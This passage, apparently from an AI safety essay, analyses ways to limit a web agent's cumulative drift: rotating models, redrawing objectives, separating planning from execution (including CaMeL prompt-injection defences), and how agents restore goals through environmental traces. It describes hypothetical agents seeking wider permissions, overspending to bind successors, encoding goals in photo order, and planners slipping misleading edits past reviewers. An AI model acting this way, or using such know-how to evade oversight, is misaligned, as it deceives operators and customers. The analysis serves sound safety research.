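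| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% | 67% |

Officials in the random pairs received smaller bribes and were less likely to return the favor when bribed. But corruption did not disappear, even though players couldn't identify their partners. Firms still tended to offer more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, so some people evidently trusted a stranger to behave as their last partner had.

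Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favors less often when they dealt with strangers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning bribes. Rotation reduced the share of bribes accepted and the number of corrupt decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes. A modified version of Abbink's experiment found more bribery with rotation than without it, and found no effect from how long pairs stayed together.

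Abbink changed who met whom but not what kind of people they were, so his experiment is evidence about breaking up relationships. It provides little evidence about diluting one model's habit among others. The comparison fits best if models exchange favors across turns, for example if one leaves a page half-finished because the next is likely to complete it. It fits poorly if each model just raises clicks on its own turn, because there is no relationship to break. The experiment also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as the need for training and lost familiarity with the work.

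### Rotating by step, by episode or by role

If four models take equal turns, each makes 25 of the hundred edits, whether they switch after every step or every fifth step. The average drift is the same as long as their leanings don't depend on what they see. The schedule matters more for plans that take several edits. Hiding the delivery charge takes two, and a model with five steps in a row can easily make both. If the models switch after every step, the next turn of the model that made the first edit comes four steps later on average. Another model may restore the delivery paragraph before then, but it may also make the second edit, so switching at every step delays a plan more reliably than it prevents one.

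It also requires a handover after every edit. A model that takes over mid-task needs more of its predecessor's context, and the more it reads, the more likely it is to continue in the same direction. Rotating between episodes lets the operator choose a natural stopping point and pass on less context. With one handover a week, the editor may also have time to compare the page with the original each time.

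Rotation by role gives different parts of every step to different models. One might draft edits while another checks them for accuracy. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes a system in which competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from AI systems, specialized agents carry out the parts, and other systems monitor the work. The furniture company's drafting model would still repeat its habit in all hundred edits, so the safeguard would depend on whether the other models flagged it.

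The operator could also give one model several roles. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on Drexler's essay that instances of one model can behave very differently if they have different instructions. Using one model is simpler than using several, but the drafter and the checker would have the same weights and probably many of the same blind spots.

A checker with different weights can still be too lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without access to the right answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher than the smaller Qwen model on the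 multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

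## Changing the objective at random

Model rotation works only if the models have different tendencies. The operator can't choose those tendencies directly but can choose the agent's objectives. The furniture company might list five things it wants from its website (clicks, completed orders, newsletter subscriptions, fewer returns and fewer calls to customer service) and have the agent pursue one at random. How much this disrupts consistency across steps depends on what is randomized and how long each random choice stays in effect.

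### Three uses of chance

An agent can choose its actions at random while its objective stays the same. For example, a quantilizer that ranks edits by clicks picks at random from the top of the list. Every edit near the top raises clicks, so the page still moves towards more clicks. This kind of randomness limits how extreme a single edit is likely to be, but it does little to break cross-step consistency.

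The operator can instead draw a random objective at the start of each episode and keep it until the reset. If episodes last a week, nobody knows on Sunday which way the agent's edits will push the page next week, but from Monday onwards they all push it the same way, so the steps are inconsistent only between weeks.

Redrawing the objective before every step also breaks consistency within the episode. The agent might shorten the delivery paragraph on Monday to raise clicks, then restore it on Tuesday to reduce returns, because customers who know the delivery charge return fewer benches.

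*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) contrasts turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. Only the driver with a destination is likely to get far. An objective drawn once per episode is like the random destination.

### What holding a draw achieves

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied this difference because they wanted agents to get further. A learning agent has to explore by trying actions whose value it doesn't yet know. The usual method, dithering, adds randomness to each action separately.

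*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with seven states in a row. The agent starts in the middle and makes three moves per episode. The left end gives a small, known reward, and the right end gives an unknown one. If a coin toss decides each move, the agent reaches the right end in one episode out of eight. If a single toss decides the direction for the whole episode, it gets there in half of them. Each extra move needed to reach the end halves the chance of success with separate tosses but doesn't affect the chance with a single toss. With 20 moves, separate tosses succeed about once in a million episodes.

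The researchers built an agent that keeps its random draw in this way. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their version has several sets of outputs, called heads, each with its own estimates. The agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and uses that head's estimates to choose actions until the episode ends.

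They tested it on chains of *N* states, with episodes of *N* + 9 steps. They counted a chain as learned once the agent had completed a hundred episodes with the highest possible reward. For any method that doesn't explore consistently over several steps, a conservative lower bound on the expected number of episodes needed to learn a chain is 99 + 2^(*N* − 11).

| States in the chain | Minimum expected episodes without multi-step exploration |
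|---|---|
| 20 | 611 |
| 30 | 524,387 |
| 40 | about 537 million |
| 50 | about 550 billion |

The researchers ran each method for 2,000 episodes, which is below this bound for any chain of 22 or more states. Only the agent that kept the same head for a whole episode did well on long chains. The same network failed when it picked a new head at every step or followed a majority vote of the heads. It was enough for one head to overrate the next untried move, because training then passed that estimate back along the chain, so no head had to favor moving right everywhere from the start.

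*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) concludes that provably efficient exploration has to be consistent over several steps. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) supports this and finds that the expected learning time with dithering grows in proportion to 2^*N*.

An operator who wants to stop an agent from getting far can draw a new objective at every step. Suppose an unwanted sequence takes ten edits and has no effect until the last one, and the same half of the objectives in the pool favors each edit. With one draw per episode, the agent completes the sequence in half of all episodes. With a new draw at every step, it completes the sequence only once in 1,024 attempts. The same calculation applies to useful work, such as a better order form that might also take ten edits and help nobody until the last one is in place. Redrawing makes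 the agent just as unlikely to finish that project.

The protection is much weaker when every step brings its own reward. Osband and colleagues suggest that dithering may do well in many Atari video games because small rewards lead the agent to the best strategy. Across 49 of these games, their method reached human performance only about 30% faster on average. The difference was larger in Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with few rewards. Their agent reached the first key after 20 million frames, while the ordinary DQN had found no reward after 200 million. The web agent's mild edits are more like the games with frequent rewards, since each edit raises clicks on the day it is made. If half the objectives favor such edits, redrawing the objective every day roughly halves the number of edits.

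### Subgoals that most objectives share

Random objectives cancel out only to the extent that they disagree, and many may favor the same convergent subgoals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, which model an agent whose action in each state sets the probabilities of the next state. In many of these environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

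The proof works by counting. Turner and Tadepalli give a small example based on the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: the player dies at once, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. Suppose the agent values one outcome at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. Two of the three outcomes require survival, so dying is best in only two of the six ways to assign these values. In the other four, the agent has to stay alive to get what it wants, even though survival isn't part of any of the objectives.

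The same counting applies to permission to edit more of the company's pages. Suppose there are ten possible results, each the target of one equally likely objective, and nine of them require that permission. If the operator redraws the objective before every step, the agent still has a reason to get the permission at 90% of steps, on average. In the random walk, moving in one direction 90% of the time produces an average drift of 80 units in a hundred steps.

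The theorem has strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent acts optimally in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe, and that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, with only the labels of the states changed. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, counted equally, although designers don't choose objectives that way. The results on avoiding shutdown also concern agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future.

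If the rewards of different states are independent and follow the same distribution, an agent that counts only its next reward is equally likely to move towards many options or few. Combining redrawing with a one-step horizon could therefore remove the bias towards many options that redrawing alone would leave.

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent's decision procedure only has to be retargetable, not optimal. It is retargetable if changing a setting such as the reward function can switch the agent's choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. The companion post *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* applies this to satisficers, which accept any option that is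 good enough, and to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans.

The uniform distribution is an important qualification. A quantilizer based on the staff's own edits starts from a distribution in which requests for wider permissions are rare. Each draw can make those requests at most 1/*q* times as likely as they are in that distribution, so they stay uncommon however many objectives favor them.

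Turner has also claimed that no decision procedure based on expected utility escapes the tendency. A researcher who designs agents to hit a target value rather than maximize anything objected that the claim seemed to lack a formal proof and to assume that agents pick plans uniformly at random. They would instead choose among adequate plans by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power each plan gives the agent. The 2022 paper contains a theorem about decisions that depend only on expected utility, which weakens the objection about proof. But an agent with separate safety criteria doesn't decide by expected utility alone, so the theorem doesn't show how it would behave.

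In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow challenges the idea that most goals lead to the same behavior. Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are sampled at random over complete descriptions of the world, including how the agent acted. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds only three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards preserving present desires, and towards having more choices later.

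The last of these appears in an example where an agent is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes and a random objective, the first day's prize is the agent's favorite only one time in ten, so the agent waits nine times out of ten. But a bias towards more choices can also lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose the agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

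Gallow adds that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Most people could do more with a billion dollars, but few organize their lives around getting it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one of them.

The furniture company can take only limited reassurance from these arguments, because its objectives are not a random sample. More visitors and access to more pages would help increase clicks, orders and subscriptions alike. The objectives one business would want probably share more subgoals than Gallow's random desires do.

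Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a view between Turner's and Gallow's. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, a randomly generated goal is more likely to favor it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict such choices without further information about the agent's goals.

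An example with four outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that rates one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 prefers A, where its expected score is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that rates one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers B, where its expected score is 1/2 rather than 1/3. No ranking of the two positions by power would therefore suit both agents.

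Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behavior best for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It predicts less about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want. The effects of random objectives may therefore cancel out more fully for a web agent with modest options than for a system capable of taking control of the whole company.

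### Binding the next objective

Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their goals won't change. Redrawing an agent's objective at random makes this assumption false, and an agent that knows about the draws may plan for them. Its behavior depends on what it wants after the next draw.

An agent that wants reward, whichever objective provides it, will plan for the average of the objectives in the pool. Suppose the operator is equally likely to draw clicks or subscriptions tomorrow, and an edit today would add 4 to tomorrow's score under clicks and 6 under subscriptions. The edit is worth 5 to the agent whatever today's objective is. The average is a fixed objective, so the agent's preparations for the future remain consistent despite the redraws. This agent also has a strong reason to keep its options open.

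An agent might instead still care about today's objective after the operator replaces it. Wider permissions are then worth less to the agent, since its successor, which may be the same model with a new objective, will probably use them for something else. But the agent has a reason to restrict what its successor can do. Gallow compares this to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't act on a later desire.

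Economists have studied the same problem in governments that expect to lose power. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that knows a higher-spending one will replace it. If it is more stubborn than its successor, as the paper defines the term, it borrows more than it would if it stayed in office. The debt leaves the next government with less to spend, and total spending ends up between the levels the two would have chosen. In another model, successive governments disagree about which public goods to buy, and each uses debt to influence the next.

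A two-term example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a government collects 100 million in taxes in each term and can borrow interest-free in the first against the second term's taxes. It wants parks, its rivals want roads, and neither values the other's projects. The benefit it gets from parks is the square root of the millions spent, so each extra million adds less than the one before. If the government is certain to be re-elected, it borrows nothing and spends 100 million in each term, for a total benefit of 10 + 10 = 20.

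If the chance of re-election is *c*, it chooses the amount of borrowing *b* that maximizes

√(100 + *b*) + *c* × √(100 − *b*)

which gives

*b* = 100 × (1 − *c*²) / (1 + *c*²)

If the governing party has an even chance of re-election, it borrows 60, spends 160 on parks and leaves 40 for the second term. Both parties would gain by ruling out borrowing in advance. If each has an even chance of governing in either term, each expects a benefit of 10 without borrowing and about 9.5 with it.

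The web agent could do something similar with an advertising budget of 100 a week if it can spend next week's money early. With two equally likely objectives, by the same calculation, it takes 60 of next week's 100. With five, it has only a 0.2 chance of keeping its objective, and it takes 92. A larger pool of objectives makes steps cancel more often, but it also gives the agent more reason to act on its current objective while it can.

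Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to. If that is right, an agent need not resist the redraw. But the government in the example acts on its preferences while it still holds office, without trying to preserve them. Nobody has tested whether language models would do the same under a randomized objective. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its present actions might shape its later behavior, which suggests that some models could consider it.

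An agent with a short optimization horizon has no reason to give up reward now to bind its successor. If training counts only clicks before the next draw, the agent gains nothing by signing a year-long contract for advertisements that will raise clicks later. But it also has no reason to leave anything for its successor. In the formula, ignoring the future is the same as setting *c* to 0, and the agent then spends all of next week's budget. The operator would need to give each draw a separate budget and make sure the agent can undo its earlier edits under the next objective.

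## Separating planning from execution

The other four measures try to make an agent's steps less consistent with one another. Separating planning from execution allows the steps to be consistent, but the component that carries them out no longer decides what they lead to. A planner proposes a course of action but cannot carry it out. A person or another system decides whether to use the proposal. Executors then carry out its parts, each with a limited task and no view of the whole.

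### A spring sale

Suppose the furniture company wants to sell more benches in a two-week spring sale. The planner reads past sales figures and the current pages, then writes a plan of 20 edits. The editor strikes out a countdown and approves the other 19. The software gives each edit to an executor. One executor receives the delivery paragraph with an instruction to cut it to 40 words but still state the delivery charge. Afterwards, an assessor compares the new page with the plan and the pre-sale page.

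| Component | What it knows | What it should achieve | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Sales figures, current pages, the purpose of the sale | A plan that raises orders | The text of the plan |
| Editor | The plan, the company's interests, past complaints | A sale the company can defend to customers | Which edits go ahead |
| Executor | One paragraph and one instruction | That edit, done as described | That paragraph |
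| Assessor | The plan, the old page and the new page | An accurate report | Nothing on the website |

The executor editing the delivery paragraph can't move the link or enlarge the order button, and it has no information about whether another executor will. That makes it hard to set up a trick that takes several edits. But if the same model does all 19 edits and tends to play down charges, it can still do so a little in every paragraph it receives.

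### Putting the direction in writing

Separating planning from execution keeps the agent's objective consistent but puts it in a written plan that somebody can read before any edit goes live. All 19 edits still serve the same sale, as the company intends. The editor who approved a hundred mild edits compared each page with the previous day's and never considered their combined effect. If the planner had to submit all hundred together, the editor could see that the delivery link ends up at the foot of the page and reject the plan.

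The advantage depends on how many steps a plan covers. With a new plan every week, the editor might approve fifty mild plans in a year, and the changes would compound across plans as they once did across edits. The planner uses the same proxy each time, so its plans are likely to push the page in the same direction. The editor would need to see each new plan alongside the page as it was before the first plan.

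A written plan may also leave out the planner's reasons for it. A commenter on Drexler's post about *the open agency model* argues that developers should examine the planner's internal activity while it writes, for evidence that the plan is not deceptive.

### Drexler's agency architecture

Drexler models this arrangement on human organizations, which have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything that goes into one. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, the current version of the proposal, keeps the competing planners, human choice and specialized executors of *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Each executor has a bounded task with defined authority and resources, and separate assessment helps people revise the plans and their aims.

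Drexler claims that bounded tasks do not produce convergent subgoals, because a system that has to finish a job on time and within budget does best by using fewer resources rather than gathering more. He accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, but he sees such goals as a design choice rather than a consequence of high capability.

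The claim is most convincing for executors. An executor with an hour to shorten one paragraph has little use for access to other pages. The planner's task also has an end date, but wider permissions would help it raise orders before then, so a good plan might well include a request for them. The editor could at least see that request and refuse it. A budget also limits only what it covers, so one that covers money and time would not count any loss of customers' trust caused by an edit.

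The commenter on *the open agency model* adds that developers could also set time and budget limits for a single agent that both plans and acts. If so, they could get the benefit of bounded tasks without separating planning from execution.

### A system that only predicts

Drexler's planners still work towards a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goal. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The editor could ask how likely returns are to exceed 10% if the delivery link moves, and would get a probability instead of a recommendation.

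Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they describe. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, is intelligent but can act only by giving probabilities, and it is meant to have no goals. They reason that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, so the Scientist AI retains nothing between queries. This resembles resetting an agent after every step, but the Scientist AI also learns differently. It is trained to explain a fixed set of data, and training never rewards it for what happens in the world after a prediction.

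Users could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers, and including the results in the next query. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for action plans could also bring back the risks of convergent subgoals. A planner built from a Scientist AI would therefore need the same review as any other planner.

The latest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), puts any agency the system needs into separate code that people can audit. The predictor checks the actions this code proposes. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the code proposes to install a software patch, and the system compares the predicted consequences with safety thresholds before allowing the installation.

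The check uses log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The system withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with withholding it. The outcome can depend on whether the system checks each step or the whole plan. Suppose the threshold is 1 and each of a hundred edits to a page adds 0.05 to the log-odds that customers are seriously misled. If the system checks each edit against the page as it stands, all of them pass, and the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 60%. The system would reject the same edits as a single plan because together they add 5 to the log-odds.

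Bengio and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that coordinated errors are rare among the predictors training might start from, and that nothing in training rewards them. The proof therefore relies on the predictor's errors being inconsistent with each other. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the goals of a larger system that uses the predictor.

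### Skewed proposals and overloaded reviewers

A planner trained to raise clicks will tend to propose plans that raise clicks, and an editor who only chooses among those plans can't choose one the planner never offers. Competing planners help if their biases differ. Suppose each of three planners has a 30% chance of proposing a plan that hides the delivery charge. If their choices are independent, the editor will have no honest plan to choose from 2.7% of the time. If they always make the same choice, that rises to 30%. Different models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would probably be somewhere in between.

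A plan can be skewed without deception. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan uses its owner's resources as effectively as possible, including the AI system itself. For the furniture company, the most efficient plan might be to let the planner edit the pages directly and skip the review. That would save the editor's time and might well sell more benches.

Reviewers may also miss flaws in a plan. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary of a plan may omit an important drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. Gwern adds that people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that people tire of requests to approve risky actions and tend to ignore them.

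Approving one plan instead of a hundred edits means fewer requests, but each takes much more work to review. Suppose a plan contains a hundred edits, two of which together hide the delivery charge, and the editor has time to examine ten at random. The editor has a 19% chance of examining at least one of the two, but each looks harmless by itself, and the chance of examining both is less than 1%. The editor would do better to look at a mock-up of the finished page, which shows the combined effect of all hundred edits, but many plans have no equivalent.

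Another AI system could review the plan in full. Bengio and colleagues say that such a reviewer must be at least as capable as the system it checks. A company that could trust a reviewer that capable might reasonably use it as the planner instead.

### CaMeL

The best-tested separation of planning from execution comes from computer security. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL to protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page.

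CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a complete program before the system reads any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program. When a step requires reading an email, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which returns an answer but can't use tools. The planning model never receives the email. Text in the email may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

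The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving office work, banking, Slack messages and travel, with attacks hidden in some of the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks. In later reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), however, the version with CaMeL's additional rules about data blocked every attack, but its task completion fell sharply. A newer agent, RANDORI, was nearly as secure as that version and completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

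*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without those rules, so the performance losses it reports come from the separation itself. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of the AgentDojo tasks and Claude Fable 5 completed 73.2%. The researchers then divided each set of tools among several agents. With CaMeL on every agent, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, but the agents completed substantially fewer tasks. The loss was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

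On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem better at writing a program for data they haven't seen.

All these systems defend against outsiders and assume that the planning model is trustworthy. If the furniture company's planner were itself inclined to hide charges, it would write that into the program, and the interpreter would carry it out exactly. The low attack rates are therefore not evidence that a planner's goals are good. The tests show that a planner can often write a useful program without seeing the data, and that the interpreter can restrict execution to that program. This restriction would also stop an executor from adding its own steps.

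An executor might still influence the result through the program's conditional branches. If the program moves the delivery link whenever the page "looks cluttered", the model that reads the page determines whether the link moves. A model biased toward moving the link could label the page cluttered every time while still following the approved program.

Odersky and colleagues designed a system, without a separate planner and executor, for the case in which the model itself may be misaligned or malicious. The agent writes its actions as a program, and a compiler rejects any program that could send protected data somewhere it isn't allowed to go. This can prevent a harmful sequence, such as reading a secret and later sending it out, even if other permission rules would allow each step. The agents' task performance did not fall significantly. But somebody has to state in advance what needs protecting.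 The furniture company could protect its customers' addresses this way, but it would be much harder to write a rule against misleading pages.

### When the plan meets a surprise

Suppose the benches sell out on the third day of the sale, but an executor still has approved instructions to enlarge the order button. The executor can follow them anyway, stop and wait for a new plan, or improvise.

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to fixing the plan before seeing the data. Sometimes an agent discovers that it needs another action only after reading a result, and the program doesn't include that action. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the program might continue with the wrong data.

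Stopping is safer, but it can happen often. If there is a 5% chance that something unexpected happens at each of the 19 approved edits, the plan will finish without stopping only 38% of the time.

The planner can prepare for surprises by writing branches, but these multiply quickly, since ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties give 1,024 possible combinations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where much more can go wrong than in AgentDojo.

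| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

Foerster and colleagues note that people can inspect or approve a plan before it runs. But they would have to read four times as much code for computer-use plans as for AgentDojo, and about half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run.

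The system retained up to 57% of the performance of an unprotected frontier model when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the separated system completed 62 by this measure but only 31 in a single attempt. Repeated attempts are less useful on a live website, where customers see the failures.

The researchers also tested a design that calls the planner again at every step without showing it the screen. Its success was similar on the 60-task comparison set, but its token overhead relative to an unprotected agent was 29.6×, compared with 1.88× for planning once. Continual replanning also leaves a human reviewer with no complete plan to approve in advance.

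These designs are also harder to apply to web agents. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that they work best when the planner knows every available action and its side effects beforehand. Browser clicks and a website's internal interfaces don't provide that information directly.

An executor that improvises avoids the delay, but it has to know what an edit is for to improvise well. If the company tells it that the purpose is to sell more benches, it has the same objective as the planner. If it also has wide permissions and often changes the plan, it is much like the original web agent. The company could instead let executors make only listed substitutions, such as showing a different bench, and have them send any other change back to the planner.

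### Can advisers compete with agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues, partly on economic grounds, that AI systems limited to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. People usually want a job done, not advice on how to do it, and a person who has to approve every action slows the system down. If the person accounts for half the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI system can only make the process twice as fast.

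The person may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the players at first improved on the programs' choices. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the players' mistakes increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data and run experiments learns more efficiently than one that is given a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as an adviser.

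In a 2018 talk, Drexler called agents "great" and said the question was what kind to use and for what scope. His architecture has many components that act, but none with an open-ended goal of its own. He expects people in charge to want options from their planners because they won't want to give up power. He also thinks they will have time to choose, since strategy unfolds relatively slowly.

How much a reviewer slows things down depends on the work. The furniture company counts its clicks once a day, so an hour spent reading a two-week plan barely delays it. A trading firm that acts within microseconds can't have a person approve each trade, though a person could still set the strategy and its limits.

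The argument about intelligence is harder to answer. Executors can run experiments, such as showing two versions of a page to different visitors, and the planner can learn from the results. But CaMeL keeps such results from the planner for security. Learning from them will improve the planner's plans but also teach it which edits raise clicks by confusing people. Some researchers reply that most of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict fixed data, with training on actions added later. If so, a planner that never acts may be nearly as capable as one that does.

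Good planners may also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* argues that language models that can plan but not act will speed up agents once developers build them. To turn its planner and executors into a single agent, the furniture company would only have to send each plan straight to the executors without showing it to the editor.

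## Restoring consistency through notes in the environment

All five measures leave the environment in place, and what an agent reads there can replace memory that the operator has cleared. The theory behind this substitution predates language models and starts with agents that have no memory.

### One bit outside the agent

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling trained simple agents that choose each action only from what they observe at that moment. In their load-unload task, a cart moves along a line of five locations. It starts at the unloading point on the left and earns a reward for bringing back a load from the loading point on the right. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so at the three locations in between it observes the same thing in both directions, but it needs to go right on the way out and left on the way back.

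No fixed rule based on these observations can complete the trip. A cart that always goes right at the middle location never returns, and one that always goes left never arrives. The cart could toss a coin at each of the three locations, but the round trip, which needs only eight moves, would then take 32 on average.

Now give the cart one bit of external memory, a switch that it can see and flip. The following rule solves the task.

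| What the cart sees | Bit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading point, or a location in between | On | Go right |
| Loading point | On | Turn the bit off |
| Loading point, or a location in between | Off | Go left |

If the bit starts on, the cart moves right four times, uses one step to turn the bit off, and moves left four times. Most of the training runs reached this nine-step optimum and kept to it. The cart still has no memory, but it behaves as if it had one because its observations now include a mark it made earlier.

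Peshkin and colleagues note that with enough bits of this kind, the best memoryless rule makes the whole system behave optimally, but that rule can be hard to learn. In a variant with a second loading point, where the cart was punished for picking up the wrong load, only one of their two learning methods consistently came close to the best solution. So the agent needs a place to write, and it must also learn, or already know, what to write there and how to read it.

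Language models have a large advantage here because they can already read and write sentences. The web agent can also store far more than one bit in its environment. Ten product photographs can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so their order can encode nearly 22 bits, enough to identify one goal in a list of a million if a later run can decode it.

### Traces that nobody meant to leave

The cart's designers gave it a bit and the actions for changing it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, studied environments that preserve traces of the past without anyone having provided a memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier, different observation. If *O*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, then *o* is an artifact of *o*′ when, for some earlier step *t*′,

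P(*O*ₜ′ = *o*′ | *O*ₜ = *o*) = 1

One example is a reader who always folds the corner of a page before closing the book. If they later find a folded corner, they know they saw that page unfolded earlier, even if they have forgotten it.

The Artifact Reduction Theorem states what such an observation saves. Let *H* be a history of *m* observations, at least one of them an artifact. Then there is a shorter history *H*′, with *m* − 1 observations, for which

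I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = I(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The agent can predict the next observation as well from the shorter history as from the full one, so it can forget at least one observation. With several artifacts it can forget more, provided they reveal different observations.

Suppose the furniture company's delivery link appears at the foot of a page only after somebody has cut the delivery paragraph to one line. An agent that finds the link there on Monday knows that the paragraph was once longer, even though it has no record of the earlier version. Real pages are less reliable evidence, since somebody may have put the link there from the start. The theorem covers only certain knowledge, and Martin and colleagues leave partial evidence to later work. The theorem also concerns past observations, not purposes,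 and the link's position doesn't show why somebody cut the paragraph.

The researchers then tested whether learning agents use such traces. An agent had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid while seeing only the nine cells around it. Its only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, after which it returned to the start. In some versions, a path was visible on the ground. The researchers varied the agent's capacity, measured by its number of learnable weights, and trained each version from 30 random starting points.

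The simplest agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal when there was no path. They reached it reliably with fewer when the shortest path was visible. An agent with 16 weights and a visible path earned more than one with 64 weights and no path. By the paper's definition, the environment substituted for up to 48 weights.

Some of this benefit may depend little on records of past behavior. Smaller agents of this type also received a smaller image, so capacity and visual input varied together. Geometric landmarks also helped in a few comparisons, even though they recorded no behavior, possibly because they made locations easier to tell apart.

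The most relevant test used a trail left by the agent itself. It marked each cell it visited, and the mark slowly faded. Total reward rose at almost every capacity, and an agent with 256 weights did at least as well as a larger one without a trail. The evidence at 400 weights was weaker and not statistically significant. Nothing in the reward encouraged the agent to leave or follow a trail. It left one just by moving, and learned to use it through ordinary training.

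The web agent's edits leave traces in the same way, and an operator who looks only for deliberate messages would miss them.

### Leaving, finding and acting

Information in the environment can restore an objective only if an earlier run leaves it there, a later run finds it, and the later run acts on it. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, consistency returns 20% of the time. An operator can therefore make restoration less likely by disrupting whichever step is easiest to reach.

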